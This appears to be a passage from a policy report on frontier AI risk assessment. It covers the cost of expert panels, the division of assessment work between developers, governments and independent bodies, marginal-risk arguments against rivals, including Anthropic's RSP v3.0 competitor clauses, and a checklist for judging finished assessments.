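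Jackson and colleagues describe expert elicitation as costly but give no figures. SaferAI's studies allow a rough calculation. At the pace of its pilot workshop, the 50 estimates it later requested from each ransomware expert would take about six hours. Nine experts would need 56 hours between them for one scenario and about 500 hours for nine scenarios. At $500 an hour, the experts would cost $250,000, and a large AI company could easily afford that plus the salaries of the researchers who build the models.

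Finding the experts is harder. At SaferAI's acceptance rate of nine in 43, filling nine panels with different people would require approaching 387 experts. The workshop participants thought that few experts know both their own field and AI, though such experts may become more common as more professionals use AI at work.

### Scarce experts and closed data

The electricity case would need someone who tracks hackers, an engineer who knows how control room staff behave, a specialist on the rival government and a facilitator to run the panel. The Code suggests qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. A company could meet these with a team of security researchers that includes no one who has studied human error or international politics.

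The data is also scattered among organisations that have reasons not to share it.

| Information | Usual holder | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, safeguards and usage logs | The developer | Trade secrets and users' privacy |
| Capabilities and safeguards of rival models | Other developers | Competition |
| Tools and intentions of state hackers | Intelligence agencies | Secrecy laws |
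| Failed and successful attacks | Victims, insurers and security companies | Reputation and legal liability |
| Operators' error rates | Organisations that use the system | Fear of blame |

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and a few trusted organisations see the details. In the electricity case, the developer could publish the diagram of the risk pathway but give the backups' failure rate only to the network operator and a government body, because it would also be useful to attackers. Jackson and colleagues also propose legal protection for people who disclose an unfixed risk in good faith. For incident reports, workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral channel set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

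An intelligence agency can sometimes make secret information usable without revealing it. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 0.01 successful attacks a year and the agency expects at most 10 attempts a year. It can tell the developer that the chance of success per attempt must not exceed 0.001, and the developer can test for that. But if the limit of 0.01 is public, anyone who knows the threshold can divide 0.01 by 0.001 and recover the agency's estimate of 10 attempts. To prevent this, the agency would have to round the threshold or keep the limit confidential.

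### Three ways to divide the work

If the developer does the whole assessment, the people who know the system best can start before anyone else has access to it. Anthropic comes close to this. Under its policy, company experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has about 60 pages on one threat, models that act against human intentions in high-stakes settings, and includes a review of that analysis by the company's own model, Claude.

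The developer needs to hire experts on attackers, operators and politics, and it will still lack classified information and its rivals' data. The larger problem is that it has a stake in the result. In the earlier example with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, assuming 3 attempts a year instead of 10 brings the risk just below the limit. Another laboratory can repeat the test behind the 0.3%, but it is hard to show that 3 attempts a year is too low. A developer that wants a favourable result can therefore get one through its assumptions about the inputs that are hardest to check, even without being consciously dishonest.

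The law can add to this problem. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

Outside review helps only if it comes in time and the developer does not control it. Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but requires a review only when a report covers extremely capable models and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the board may decide before it sees their comments. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review and must approve the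 reviewers. Such checks are rare elsewhere, and seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Under another arrangement, *the developer supplies technical results and a government body adds the threat and political inputs*. The body needs staff with security clearance who understand AI tests, and the legal power to obtain results before a model is released. Some of the workshop participants cited by Jackson and colleagues favoured a similar split, with developers building a basic risk model and outsiders challenging or extending it. The Code partly provides for government input. It requires companies to consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel when they identify risks, but the companies still do the modelling.

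This division can fail when the two halves are combined. If the developer reports one average success rate and the government multiplies it by an average number of attempts, they will overlook that a crisis may bring both more attempts and more skilful attackers. The government should therefore request separate results for each kind of attacker. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government's inputs, and a government may have reasons to want a low estimate. For example, it might plan to use the system in its armed forces or want its national companies to stay ahead.

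*An independent body that maintains shared scenarios* would save companies work. If ten companies each convened nine panels of nine experts, they would have to fill 810 places instead of the 81 needed for one shared set. The companies would also make the same assumptions about attackers, so a regulator could compare their results. The body would need stable funding, access to incident data and permission to revise its scenarios without every company's consent.

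The companies would also share the panel's mistakes. If it underestimated the number of attackers by half, all ten companies' estimates would be too low. Jackson and colleagues discuss the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the findings of many separately built models, as a possible precedent. They warn that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that it has tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. AI companies and their governments would also have reasons to prefer low estimates. A smaller expert body could work faster, but might struggle to earn trust or obtain data.

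A combination seems better than any of these alone. Developers have to run many of the technical tests because they have the models, and only governments can supply classified information. An independent body could provide the remaining human inputs, so that no company chooses the numbers used in its own assessment. Whoever helps a developer build its assessment should not later audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random so that companies cannot pick lenient ones. Until an independent body exists, a developer can at least publish its human inputs before it knows the test results, which makes it harder to adjust the inputs to fit the results.

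### Marginal risk and rivals

A conflict of interest also arises when developers compare themselves with rivals to assess marginal risk, which excludes the danger that the rivals' present or future models would create anyway. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one company can achieve by holding back. For example, if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may not protect anyone.

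But if every company reports only its marginal risk, a large danger can go uncounted. Suppose there are 0.01 successful attacks a year without AI, and 0.05 once any of five companies offers a sufficiently capable model. Further models make no difference because criminals need only one. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, given the other four. Yet the five models together add 0.04 attacks a year. The Shapley value would divide this increase equally, making each company responsible for 0.008 attacks a year.

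The argument is weaker still when it relies on a release that has not happened yet. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model in six months, going first adds 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 attacks. If the rival would have waited three years, going first adds 0.12, six times as many. The company making the forecast benefits from a shorter estimate, and its own release may prompt the rival to hurry. Once the company has released its model, nobody can find out how long the rival would have waited.

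The Code allows comparisons with other models within fairly strict limits. A company does not have to follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can check that comparison. To use a rival's model as a safe reference, a company would need all the information needed to assess it fully, including its parameters. Companies rarely have that information for a competitor's best model.

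Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes delays depend on competitors. The policy's central commitments apply to "highly capable" models, defined at the time as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

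| Situation | What version 3.0 promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until this is done |
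| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation in which competitive pressure is probably strongest. If every developer adopted the commitment in the first row, it would bind at most one of them at a time, and none of them in a close race.

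Other developers have comparable clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival developed or released a highly capable system without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind was less specific in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

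Anthropic justifies its change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's further argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high capability threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that key commitments might change if other developers did not make similar ones.

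The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on, making future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, he objected that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so everything depends on trust. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if several companies measure risk against their competitors, they may weaken their standards together.

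The critics are right that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are careful. A promise to hold back if others do can still make sense in a trust dilemma, but only if each side can check what the other is doing. The policy does include some protection against abuse. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Readers can then see both the absolute and the marginal risk, which is the most important safeguard against misuse of the argument.

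The July version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. So a developer may hold back despite competition. However, a pause in general release is narrower than a pause in development, and a company can end a voluntary pause when it chooses.

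### What a rough estimate can support

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may be good enough for one purpose but not another. Estimates that show only the direction of an effect, or only a lower bound, may be enough for setting priorities, but enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

Even a large error can leave the ranking of options unchanged if it affects them all in the same proportion. If the electricity case has three times as many hostile groups as the assessor thought, the estimate rises from 0.051 to 0.153 blackouts a year without any safeguard, and from 0.034 to 0.102 if better alarm handling halves the number of missed alarms. Better alarm handling is still the best of the safeguards compared earlier, but the estimate now exceeds a limit of 0.1 blackouts a year with or without it.

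A rough model also helps find bottlenecks (the steps where a safeguard would stop the most attacks) and choose what to test next, such as the attackers' success rate in the electricity case. A mistake at this stage may waste some money or effort, but it does not by itself expose the public to a dangerous system.

Even a correct ranking is not enough to decide how much to spend. Halving missed alarms prevents 0.017 blackouts a year in the original model and 0.051 with three times as many groups. If a blackout costs $100 million, the improvement is worth $1.7 million or $5.1 million a year. A network operator considering a programme that costs $3 million needs to know which figure is more accurate.

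A legal limit requires more, because different assessors must reach the same answer. In the earlier example of two expert panels, one estimated that AI would multiply expected harm by 3.9 and the other by 10.1. If the law allowed at most a fivefold increase, the product would be legal under only the first panel's estimate, and companies would soon learn to hire that panel. California's SB 53 avoids this difficulty by leaving out probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines a risk as catastrophic if a system could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

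One solution is for the regulator to fix the human inputs in advance. It could use a risk model once to decide that companies must assume, for example, ten attempts a year, then set a maximum chance of success per attempt. Companies would then have to pass a technical test and would not need to argue about criminals' motives. The regulator would need to revise the figure when attackers' behaviour changed, and a company could still claim that its own customers are unusually trustworthy. But the argument about the figure would happen in public, before anyone knew which products it would affect.

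Approving a release is the most demanding use of a risk assessment. The Code lets companies proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable with a safety margin, so a lower bound on the risk is not enough. The assessor needs cautious values for all uncertain inputs, an allowance for missing scenarios and a review by someone who does not profit from the release.

The Code also requires companies to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. These can naturally include human and political assumptions. In the electricity case, with a limit of 0.1 blackouts a year, a developer could write that its approval lapses if crises occur in more than one year in three, or if more than 6% of attempts succeed. Somebody then has to watch for these changes and be able to withdraw the system.

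### Judging a finished assessment

A reader who cannot repeat the calculations can still look for signs that an assessment is unfit for its purpose.

| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Which decision is the estimate meant to support, and what is the highest acceptable risk? | The report calls the risk "acceptable" without a limit, or sets the limit after the result is known. |
| Who attacks, operates and oversees the system, and what is the evidence about them? | "Malicious actors" have no stated number, skill or budget, or a test score stands in for the likelihood of harm. |
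| Could one event, such as a crisis, make several inputs worse at once? | The assessor multiplies averages and never mentions dependence. |
| How wide is the plausible range, and which input contributes most to it? | There is a single precise figure and no sensitivity analysis. |
| Which scenarios are missing? | The report presents a partial total as the whole risk. |
| Does the result depend on what rivals do? | Only marginal risk appears, or the comparison is with a product nobody has released. |
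| Who chose the inputs, and who could challenge them before the decision? | The developer chose them alone, or the outside review is dated after the release. |
| What would make the assessment out of date, and who is watching for it? | It has no expiry conditions, or nobody has the authority to act on them. |
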